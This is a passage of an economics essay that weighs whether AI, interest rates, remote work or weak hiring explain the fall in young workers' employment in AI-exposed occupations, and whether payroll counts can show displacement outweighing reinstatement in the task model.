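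Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after a hiring boom, it would have stopped once employment reached its normal level. That isn't quite certain, because a hiring boom can depress later hiring. An insurer that hired 60 young clerks in 2021 when it needed 40 would still have many of the extra clerks in 2026, now in their late twenties, and could hire fewer beginners than usual for years. But then occupations exposed to AI should have a surplus of workers in their late twenties, and employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in these occupations has, if anything, lagged as well.

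Other data also suggest that conditions in AI-exposed jobs began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in 22 broad occupation groups would claim benefits. The risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in the groups highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards.

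People looking for a first job often cannot claim these benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were already behind before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and little changed at the launch. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs overall, so their difficulties went beyond jobs that AI could do.

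This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT was hurting exposed jobs in 2022, but it is weaker evidence about 2026. Frank and colleagues note that language models have improved continuously, so no date cleanly separates a labor market with AI from one without it. An effect that grew as the models improved would not have appeared as a sudden break in November 2022.

In the February 2026 note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen moved closer to the other side by conceding that the declines before 2024 were probably due at least partly to factors other than AI. When they removed changes that affected a whole firm at once, the relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. Such within-firm estimates are sensitive to data processing, so the date is uncertain. Still, it is plausible that other forces started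 the decline and that AI has added to it since about 2024.

### Interest rates

The most commonly proposed earlier cause is the rise in US interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding hire fewer people.

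Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that this fits the data better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check their evidence on timing. Job ads in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. By June 2023, young software engineers and customer service workers had already seen almost half of the employment decline that the Stanford study had then recorded. OpenAI did not offer a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until August 2023. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth, are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

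They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a collapse in demand for beginners. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and lays nobody off. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one takes their place, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group gains as many people from below as it loses at the top. This arithmetic is correct, but it would be the same if AI caused the freeze. It explains why a slowdown shows up first among the young, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations.

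Ads for junior and senior positions in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and the junior ads stabilized sooner. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior ads should have fallen further than senior ones. However, job ads are an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI tools can lead employers to post more openings they are less serious about filling.

To test the interest-rate explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a 2020 study's estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in monetary policy. On average, AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to interest rates than others, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, as the table shows. But the estimates come from before 2020, mainly reflect industries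 that produce goods, and do not distinguish workers by age, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected young people in technology and finance.

Frank and colleagues found the opposite using unemployment claims. Once their model allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after ChatGPT's launch made no significant additional difference. But rates were much higher after the launch than before it, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically, and the estimate for one may include the other's effect.

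Higher interest rates probably contributed to the early decline, but they don't explain the recent one well. Rates peaked in 2023 and then came down, while the gap for young workers kept growing until at least mid-2026. Tucker also estimates that monetary policy could explain at most a quarter of the decline in his data.

Two related explanations concern the technology industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Frank and colleagues also point to a tax rule that, from 2022, made firms spread the deduction for software development over five years. If either were the main cause, the gap should disappear when technology jobs are left out of the data. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

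### Remote work

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean that both put occupations in exactly the same order. Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners because it makes them harder to supervise and slows their learning. Anyone who studies AI exposure alone may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

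Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured how much the share of new hires going to junior workers had fallen by 2023–2025. The table compares jobs two standard deviations apart in exposure. For remote work, that is about the difference between construction carpenters and financial analysts.

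| Extra fall in the junior share of hires (percentage points) | Each trait on its own | Both traits together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| AI exposure | 3.2 | 0.9 |

AI exposure alone predicts almost as large a fall as remote work, but most of its effect disappears when the calculation includes both, while most of the remote work effect remains. Lambert and Schindler also compared firms with a similar mix of occupations. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted their hires and job ads away from beginners by about 1 to 1.3 points more than the other firms did.

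When two traits overlap this much, researchers tend to attribute the effect to the one they measure better. The remote-work score comes from what employers offered in job ads, while the AI score is a 2023 rating of what language models might be able to do. Lambert and Schindler concluded from simulations that errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. However, the simulations covered only random errors, and the score also has systematic ones, such as rating receptionists as highly exposed when few of them use AI. They do not rule out strong effects of AI, and they had no measure of which firms had adopted it.

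*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports similar results for unemployment. Among college graduates under 29, unemployment rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase came from occupations that suit remote work, where young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates soon returned to its earlier level. From this pattern, Emanuel et al. estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment up to 2024. The estimate is rough, and it is too high if anything else hurt young people in the same occupations.

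Emanuel's evidence from one Fortune 500 company is more convincing about the mechanism. Employees who sat near their teammates got more feedback, and the difference was greatest for younger employees. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them after they reopened, except on teams spread over several locations. Neither interest rates nor AI would explain that exception.

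Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless find that remote work explains little of the gap in the ADP data, even when they use Lambert and Schindler's measure. When they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement must come from the data or the definition of a junior worker. Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers in online profiles, mainly by job seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify them in payroll records by age.

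The gap also appears in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, so remote work cannot be the direct cause there. It isn't obvious that generative AI is the cause either, since so few receptionists use it at work. An employer could still replace a receptionist with an AI phone system that no receptionist uses, but could also do so with older software.

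Remote work and AI may also have acted together. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate pieces of routine work that machines could read. If a firm first moved its clerks' work online and then gave it to software, the job losses required both changes, and there is no correct way to attribute a share to each.

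### A market with little hiring

American employers have been hiring fewer workers of almost every kind. By early 2026, monthly hires were about 3.3 percent of employment, a level last seen in 2013 and 2014, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). The hiring rate has fallen most in leisure and hospitality, and it has fallen less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole. The Institute interprets this as a sign of a generally weak labor market rather than a structural change such as AI.

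In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens estimate how much several forces contributed. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points and their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. The drop in job openings explained the largest part of both. Rising demand for workers with AI skills accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in employment and a third of the rise in unemployment. (The contributions can add up to more than 100 percent because other forces worked in the opposite direction.)

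These figures don't measure how much of the decline AI caused. Rodgers and Kassens counted job ads that asked for AI skills, which shows that employers want different people but not that software has replaced anyone. Job openings are also a doubtful control. If an insurer buys AI software and stops advertising for clerks, the lost openings count as weak demand, even though AI caused them.

A general slowdown could explain a gap between occupations only if AI-exposed jobs depended more on new hires. To some extent they do, because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, when workers of the same age in other occupations already have jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where this difference should matter less.

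### The gap in national data

The payroll records may also exaggerate the national gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed between 2022 and 2024, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Percentage points | ADP | American Community Survey (95% interval) |
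|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The survey and the ADP payroll data agree in office industries, so the gap there is unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's clients, although the survey's interval is wide. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people gaining ground in exposed jobs. Some of this gain may be a statistical artifact, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration and revised the weights it uses to scale up the 2024 answers. Without weights, the survey's overall gap is −4.7 points, still far smaller than the gap in the payroll data.

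Young people may also have moved from ADP's mostly larger clients to firms outside the sample. A graduate who joins a small startup outside the sample instead of a big insurer is missing from the payroll records but still counted as employed in the household survey. The 19 percent gap is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the ADP gap has grown considerably since.

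### Studies that find little or no effect

Several studies of unemployment find no sign of an effect from AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when firms used AI widely enough for graduates to notice. They used data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

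Young graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one made the rate almost 2 percentage points higher, though its increase in 2026 was still not significant. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work was more common.

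This is evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because it compares 2026 with the previous four years, when the payroll gap was already growing. The unemployment rate also doesn't count graduates who have jobs outside the field they wanted, such as a would-be analyst working in a café.

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022, although they saw tentative signs that firms had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) examined the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. It found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. It also found no visible relationship between exposure and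 employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update also found stability.

These results do not contradict the payroll data. The roughly 120 missing jobs per 1,000 young workers amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the ADP sample, which a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss.

The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. Most studies measure only which occupations AI could affect, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measure which workers and workplaces use it. They surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked their answers to government records of pay, hours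 and employment. They then compared how these outcomes had changed for adopters and non-adopters since before ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They did find the familiar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training.

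### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

The Danish result is what we would expect if AI had not caused the decline, but it could also appear if AI had caused it, because firms that don't use AI don't show what would have happened without AI.

Firms that don't use AI can still lose jobs because of it, since they compete with firms that do. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 young clerks. One buys AI software, cuts its prices and wins customers from the other. It needs fewer clerks per customer but has more customers, so it still employs 100. Its rival has lost business and now employs 80. A researcher who compares the two will find that the firm with AI kept more of its clerks, although AI has eliminated 20 jobs across the two firms.

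Firms can also react to AI before they use it. If the second insurer expects to buy the same software next year, it may stop hiring beginners now. If both insurers cut their hiring by the same amount, comparing them will show no effect. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) describes separating anticipation from adoption as a central challenge for this kind of research.

Firms that adopt AI already differ from those that don't. A growing company may be more willing to invest in AI tools, and its growth can hide the jobs that the tools replace. A struggling company may buy them to cut staff, which would make AI seem to cause more job losses than it does. Comparing each firm with its own past removes permanent differences between firms, but not the effect of a change in a firm's business that coincided with adoption.

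It is also hard to tell who has adopted AI. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one on the job, and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use and supplied chatbots and training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use, which would tend to make any effect look smaller.

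Other measures of adoption give different results. Frank and colleagues cite a study of American firms that advertised jobs for generative-AI specialists. From 2023 on, junior employment at these firms fell relative to firms that had placed no such ads. But a firm that hires AI specialists is probably reorganizing in other ways too.

The Danish study rules out the simplest explanation, that firms gave their staff chatbots and quickly stopped needing beginners. But its employment data end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. Today's AI agents can often complete a day's programming work on their own. If AI's effect on young workers began only around 2024, the study would have detected little of it.

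### How much of the gap could be due to AI?

Some of the Stanford evidence points to AI in particular, because young workers' employment fell further in occupations where people more often delegate whole tasks to Claude. Where this delegation was one standard deviation more common, employment fell by almost 10 points more among 22-to-25-year-olds, less than 4 points more among 26-to-30-year-olds, and less than 1 point more among workers over 40. Using Claude only for help with the work had no clear relationship with young people's employment. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, but the calculation did not control for either of them or for education. Jobs that people readily delegate to AI may also be easy to send abroad or to automate with older software.

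For young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations at ADP's clients, the estimates are consistent with an AI effect anywhere from zero to about 18 percentage points, but both extremes seem unlikely. If AI had no effect, some other cause must have kept widening the gap for years after interest rates peaked, affected mainly the young, and reached jobs that nobody does from home. If AI explains all 18 points, the forces that were already hurting exposed jobs in early 2022 must have stopped having an effect by the end of that year. The estimates that control for education, at 8 or 9 points, are a reasonable middle value, though their margins of error include zero.

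Part of any AI effect on the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations may come from job growth in the less exposed ones. Building data centers, for example, creates work for electricians and construction workers, which widens the gap even if AI does not reduce employment among young programmers.

If AI caused half the shortfall in the ADP data, it would account for about 60 missing jobs per 1,000 young workers, or less than 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample.

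## Can job counts show whether displacement exceeds reinstatement?

The decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations would not show that displacement exceeds reinstatement, even if AI caused all of it. Displacement and reinstatement are changes in the tasks people do, whereas payroll records count the people employed. An occupation can shrink even if machines have taken over none of its tasks, and people can take on new tasks without any change in the number of jobs.

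### Three explanations for the same fall

If AI leads the insurer to employ about 90 claims clerks instead of 100, the obvious explanation is displacement, meaning that the task of reading claims has moved from people to capital, in this case software.

But the clerks may have kept all their tasks and become faster at them. If AI lets each clerk handle 25 percent more claims, the effect on jobs depends on how much more insurance the firm sells when its prices fall. In a simple case, clerks' pay is the firm's only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. If each 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent, the firm ends up with about 89 clerks. If it raises sales by about 1.5 percent, the firm ends up with about 112. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how demand responds.

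Senior staff may also have absorbed the beginners' work, which can happen without any change in job titles. An experienced adjuster who used to pass letters to a junior clerk may now find it quicker to have AI draft them and then finish them herself. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which 20 percent said that AI now handles at least one task that previously went to a coworker or contractor.

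*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models experts who give tasks to machines where possible and hire beginners for the rest. If each expert has ten tasks to divide this way and AI raises the number that machines can do from four to six, each expert needs four beginners instead of six. The total number of beginners also depends on how many experts are in business. In this example, it would stay the same if there were 50% more experts.

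These explanations have different consequences for labor as a whole. Displacement lowers the labor share, while making clerks faster at their existing tasks changes it only slightly. If senior staff do more of the work themselves, pay may simply move from younger to older employees. The distinction between displacing clerks and making them faster also depends on how tasks are defined. Software that produces a first draft makes a clerk faster if "writing letters" is one task, but displaces the clerk from a task if drafting and checking are separate.

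All three explanations can produce a decline concentrated among the young, as in the payroll data, because the youngest group shrinks first at any firm that adjusts by hiring less. So we can't use the age pattern to choose between them.

### Two economies with the same job losses

Even clear evidence of displacement in one occupation would not show how much reinstatement has occurred. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines do the tasks up to point I and people do those from I to N. When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, the labor share is N−I.

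Two hypothetical economies both start with I at 0.40 and N at 1, so workers receive 60 percent of income. Each has 600 workers, including 100 in an exposed occupation that covers the tasks from 0.40 to 0.50. AI then raises I to 0.45 in both economies, which automates half of that occupation's tasks. N rises to 1.05 in one economy and stays at 1 in the other. The example holds total output and wages constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

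| | Both economies before | Automation only | Automation and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Workers in the exposed occupation | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Workers on other existing tasks | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Workers on new tasks | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Labor share | 60% | 55% | 60% |

The exposed occupation loses half its workers in both economies. A researcher with data on that occupation alone could not tell which economy's labor share had fallen by 5 points and which economy's had not fallen.

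The comparison can even give the wrong answer, since the exposed occupation can lose more workers in the economy where labor has kept its share. If wages adjust until all 600 people have jobs again, the occupation ends up with about 55 workers in the economy without new tasks and 50 in the economy with them, because new tasks draw people away from old ones.

The kept-pace gap has a similar problem. Suppose wages are fixed, as in the table, and statisticians count the 50 people doing new tasks under less exposed occupations. Employment in those occupations grows from 500 to 550, and the gap is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent in the economy that created no new tasks. If statisticians count the same 50 people under the exposed occupation, its employment stays at 100 and the gap doesn't show the automation.

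A gap in employment growth between two groups does not show whether their total employment rose or fell. In the ADP data, young workers' employment fell by 11 percent in exposed occupations and rose by 10 percent in the others, which gives the 19 percent gap. The gap would be the same if exposed occupations had not changed and the others had grown by 24 percent, or if exposed occupations had shrunk by 19 percent and the others had not changed. Out of every 1,000 young workers at the start, 570 were in exposed jobs, so the total would have risen to about 1,100 in the first case and fallen to about 890 in the second.

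### Why new tasks are harder to find

Displacement tends to appear as a drop in existing statistics, while new tasks often appear inside occupations that keep their old names. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. A count of people by occupation would include that growth but would not show how much of it came from new tasks.

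In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) had to compare official descriptions of the same occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find such changes. They used software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, which let them match tasks even when the wording had changed. File clerks, for example, used to punch data onto cards and now enter it into computer systems. By this method, 13 percent of the clerks' 1977 tasks had disappeared, and 5 percent of their 2018 tasks were new. The descriptions are four decades apart, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

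Occupational classifications also change slowly. The ADP study assigns job titles to the 2010 version of the US occupational codes, so someone who checks whether a company's AI systems comply with the law must be counted under an older code, perhaps the one for compliance officers. This new work makes the decline in highly exposed occupations look smaller if the code is in that group, and widens the gap between the groups if the code is in a less exposed one.

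A new kind of job at a firm in the sample still counts toward total employment, even if the classification is too old to have a category for it. But a researcher can't distinguish it from an ordinary job in the same category. If a firm outside the sample creates the job, the payroll data don't include it.

### Automating and complementary use of Claude

The payroll study comes closest to separating displacement from reinstatement when it compares different uses of Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how employment had changed in occupations where people more often hand tasks over to Claude (automating use) and in those where they more often get its help with tasks (complementary use). Each estimate held the other kind of use and the overall amount of use constant.

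The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use. The earlier usage data come from Anthropic's March 2025 release and the later data from three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. A star marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Age | Automating use, earlier data | Automating use, later data | Complementary use, earlier data | Complementary use, later data |
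|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI affects employment. The results for automating use among young people and complementary use among people in their forties barely change with the choice of usage data. The pattern is good evidence that the type of AI use matters, not only the amount.

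The −9.8 and the +2.4 can't be treated as displacement and reinstatement, because complementary use is not the same as a new task. If an accountant asks Claude to help improve a tax memo, the conversation counts as complementary, although accountants have always written tax memos. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task already on the O\*NET list, so if she asks for help with something that nobody did before 2022, the software assigns it to the most similar old task.

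In the task model, AI help with an existing task is closer to a rise in A_L, the productivity of labor, than to a rise in N, which represents new tasks. It can increase the demand for labor but barely changes the labor share, whereas new tasks raise both. Using AI to automate a task also doesn't always displace a worker from a job. A programmer who hands over routine coding may spend the time on another project, and her employer may want more programmers if software becomes cheaper to produce.

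Complementary use may eventually lead to new tasks. In Autor and colleagues' study of patents, occupations with more inventions that augmented their output later gained more new job titles. But those patents concerned what an occupation produces, not how its workers use chatbots, and the link to new titles was weaker after 1980.

Adding the two estimates also does not give AI's net effect. The regression compares occupations with one another, so an effect common to all of them drops out. The numbers in the table would be the same if AI created enough business to raise employment by 3 percent in every occupation, or if it reduced employment by 3 percent in every occupation.

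### What workers report about new tasks

Researchers can ask people directly about new work in surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard found that at Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology. The share was about 17 percent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots or provided tools or training.

About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35 percent involved checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. For example, marketing staff refined AI-written advertisements, and legal staff wrote rules for using chatbots. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent reported new workloads, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of chatbots.

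This is direct evidence that new tasks appear inside old occupations, but it does not yet show reinstatement in the model's sense, which requires employers to demand more labor. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among workers who performed the new tasks. Most chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other work. A clerk who saves an hour on letters and spends it checking the software's decisions has swapped one task for another, with no change in her pay or hours.

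Some new tasks also differ from those in the model, where firms adopt a task only because it makes production more efficient. A teacher who has to detect homework written by AI is doing new work, but the school may not produce any more education. Other new tasks may be temporary. A firm may need fewer people to work on fitting AI into its procedures once the AI is in place.

Evidence from Europe also shows new tasks more clearly than it shows an effect of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, with most interviews held in the first half of 2024. Of the workers, 34 percent said technology had created new tasks for them to at least some extent, and 24 percent said it had removed some. But the questions covered all technology, and only 12 percent of the workers used generative AI in their jobs.

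Workers who used AI were 10 percentage points more likely than similar workers who did not to report new tasks, and 13 points more likely to report lost ones. But people in jobs that are already changing may be the first to try AI. To reduce this problem, Henseke divided workers who used computers into 344 groups by country and broad occupation. He then used only the differences in AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure and by how common AI was elsewhere in the same country.

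With this method, he found no clear effect of AI use on task creation or task loss. His central estimate is that a 10-point rise in AI use leads another 1 percent of workers to report new tasks, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4, so the effect could still be substantial. The interviews took place before AI agents became common at work, so they are a poor guide to conditions in late 2026.

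Even if the 34 and 24 percent figures were exact, they would not show that reinstatement exceeds displacement, because they count people rather than tasks. One person may have lost half their tasks while another gained one minor duty. The survey also includes only people in work, so it leaves out anyone who lost a whole job.

A more recent American survey has the same limitation. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, reports on a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed adults from late July and early August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI was adopted, such as AI data labeler or AI compliance specialist, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

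The survey did not reach people who lost a job to AI and were still out of work, so its answers cannot show by themselves whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. For every 1,000 employed people, the answers imply 30 who lost a job to AI and later found another, and 60 who found a new kind of job. Losses would equal gains if another 30 people had lost a job to AI and were still out of work. At July's unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, there were about 43 unemployed people for every 1,000 in work, so AI would have to account for about 70 percent of them. That seems unlikely, although some people who lost jobs may have stopped looking for work and so would not be counted as unemployed.

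The larger problem is that the questions don't capture hires that never happened, which mainly account for the payroll gap. A graduate whom no insurer hired has not lost a job, so if she now works in a shop, she would answer no to Dixon's question. A new kind of job may also replace an old one at the same firm, so the 6 percent may not all be additions to employment. Dixon also cautions that workers often can't know whether AI caused a change in their jobs.

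These surveys at least record what people say has happened to them. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) list 17 occupations that they expect AI to create or expand, but this is a projection, so it can't be compared with observed losses.

### Why jobs and wages can move in opposite directions

Adding pay to the job counts would help, because the model measures labor demand by the wage bill. But a rise or fall in wages alone is as ambiguous as one in employment. Autor and Thompson explain why with two occupations that computers transformed. The table shows their estimates of employment and typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

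| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers could take over routine work in both occupations. For accounting clerks, much of that work was simple bookkeeping, and the remaining work was mostly solving problems that required training. The tasks automated for inventory clerks were among their harder ones, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, which left them mostly counting, weighing and shelving.

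Autor and Thompson's explanation depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone with more expertise can do any task that someone with less can do, but not the reverse. The second is that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Automating the simple tasks therefore leaves a job that fewer people can do, which raises pay and reduces employment. Automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people, which lowers pay and raises employment.

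They tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, rating the expertise a task required by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. Occupations whose required expertise rose tended to have higher wage growth and lower employment growth than others. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment, while those that lost tasks also lost employment, but their wages did not fall. A change in the number of tasks works like a change in demand for an occupation's workers, and a change in expertise works like a change in the supply of people who qualify.

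Job counts can mislead badly, as the accounting clerks show. Their employment fell by 31 percent between 1980 and 2018, but their typical hourly pay rose by 39 percent. If hours per worker did not change, employers spent only about 5 percent less on them in 2018 than in 1980. Under the same assumption, spending on inventory clerks rose to about 2.4 times its 1980 level, although their pay fell.

Another possible explanation is that computers made the accounting clerks so productive that the economy needed fewer of them, as with the faster claims clerks. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices, but they acknowledge it as a plausible reading of the data.

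In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the argument to AI and stress that AI's effects will depend on which tasks it automates as well as how many. If the insurer's software takes over routine claims and leaves the disputed ones to people, a 22-year-old may no longer qualify for the job, while pay may rise for those who do. If the software instead decides the disputed cases and leaves people to phone customers with the result, more 22-year-olds will qualify and pay may fall.

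In the ADP data, young workers' employment fell while their base pay changed little. This could therefore mean that AI has removed some tasks, which lowers demand for workers, and raised the expertise required for the rest, which supports pay. This pattern doesn't show how much of either has happened, or whether new tasks have appeared elsewhere.

### How much employment is missing?

Although payroll counts can't measure the balance between displacement and reinstatement, they can limit how much the missing young workers contribute to it. In the ADP data, about 120 jobs are missing per 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, and this age group makes up less than 10 percent of the sample. The shortfall as a share of all jobs is therefore at most

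0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, or about 1.2 percent.

The share of the wage bill is smaller because young workers usually earn less than average. For example, if the missing workers would have earned 60 percent of the average salary, total pay would be about 0.7 percent lower. In an economy where workers receive 60 percent of income, that would reduce the labor share to about 59.6 percent if total income stayed the same and no other workers received the lost pay.

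This calculation assumes that AI caused the entire gap, that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the others, and that none of the missing workers found jobs elsewhere. All three assumptions probably make the estimated loss too large. Applying the result to the whole country would probably overstate the loss further, because exposed occupations are overrepresented in the ADP sample and the gap in national survey data up to 2024 was much smaller.

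The calculation also leaves out every other age group, which could instead make the shortfall look too small. Suppose 26-to-30-year-olds make up 12 percent of employees, half of them work in exposed occupations, and AI has reduced their employment in those occupations by 7 percent. Including them would add about 0.4 percentage points to the shortfall. It would still miss any general gain or loss that affected exposed and less exposed occupations equally.

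The limit applies only to employment in June 2026. If later groups of young people also enter with 120 jobs missing per 1,000 and never catch up, the shortfall will spread to older ages as they replace today's workers, and could approach 12 percent of all jobs over a working life of about 40 years. If they instead enter exposed occupations a few years late or find equally good work elsewhere, the shortfall could shrink to almost nothing.

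Even the highest estimate of young workers' missing pay is so far modest by historical standards. Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry accounts imply that displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.70 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, while reinstatement raised it by 0.35 percent a year. At those rates, over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, displacement would reduce labor demand by about 2.5 percent and reinstatement would raise it by about 1.3 percent. The missing pay is smaller than either figure, so a fairly normal change in the creation of new tasks elsewhere could outweigh it or double its effect.

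## Can people keep their jobs and lose leverage, or lose jobs and keep it?

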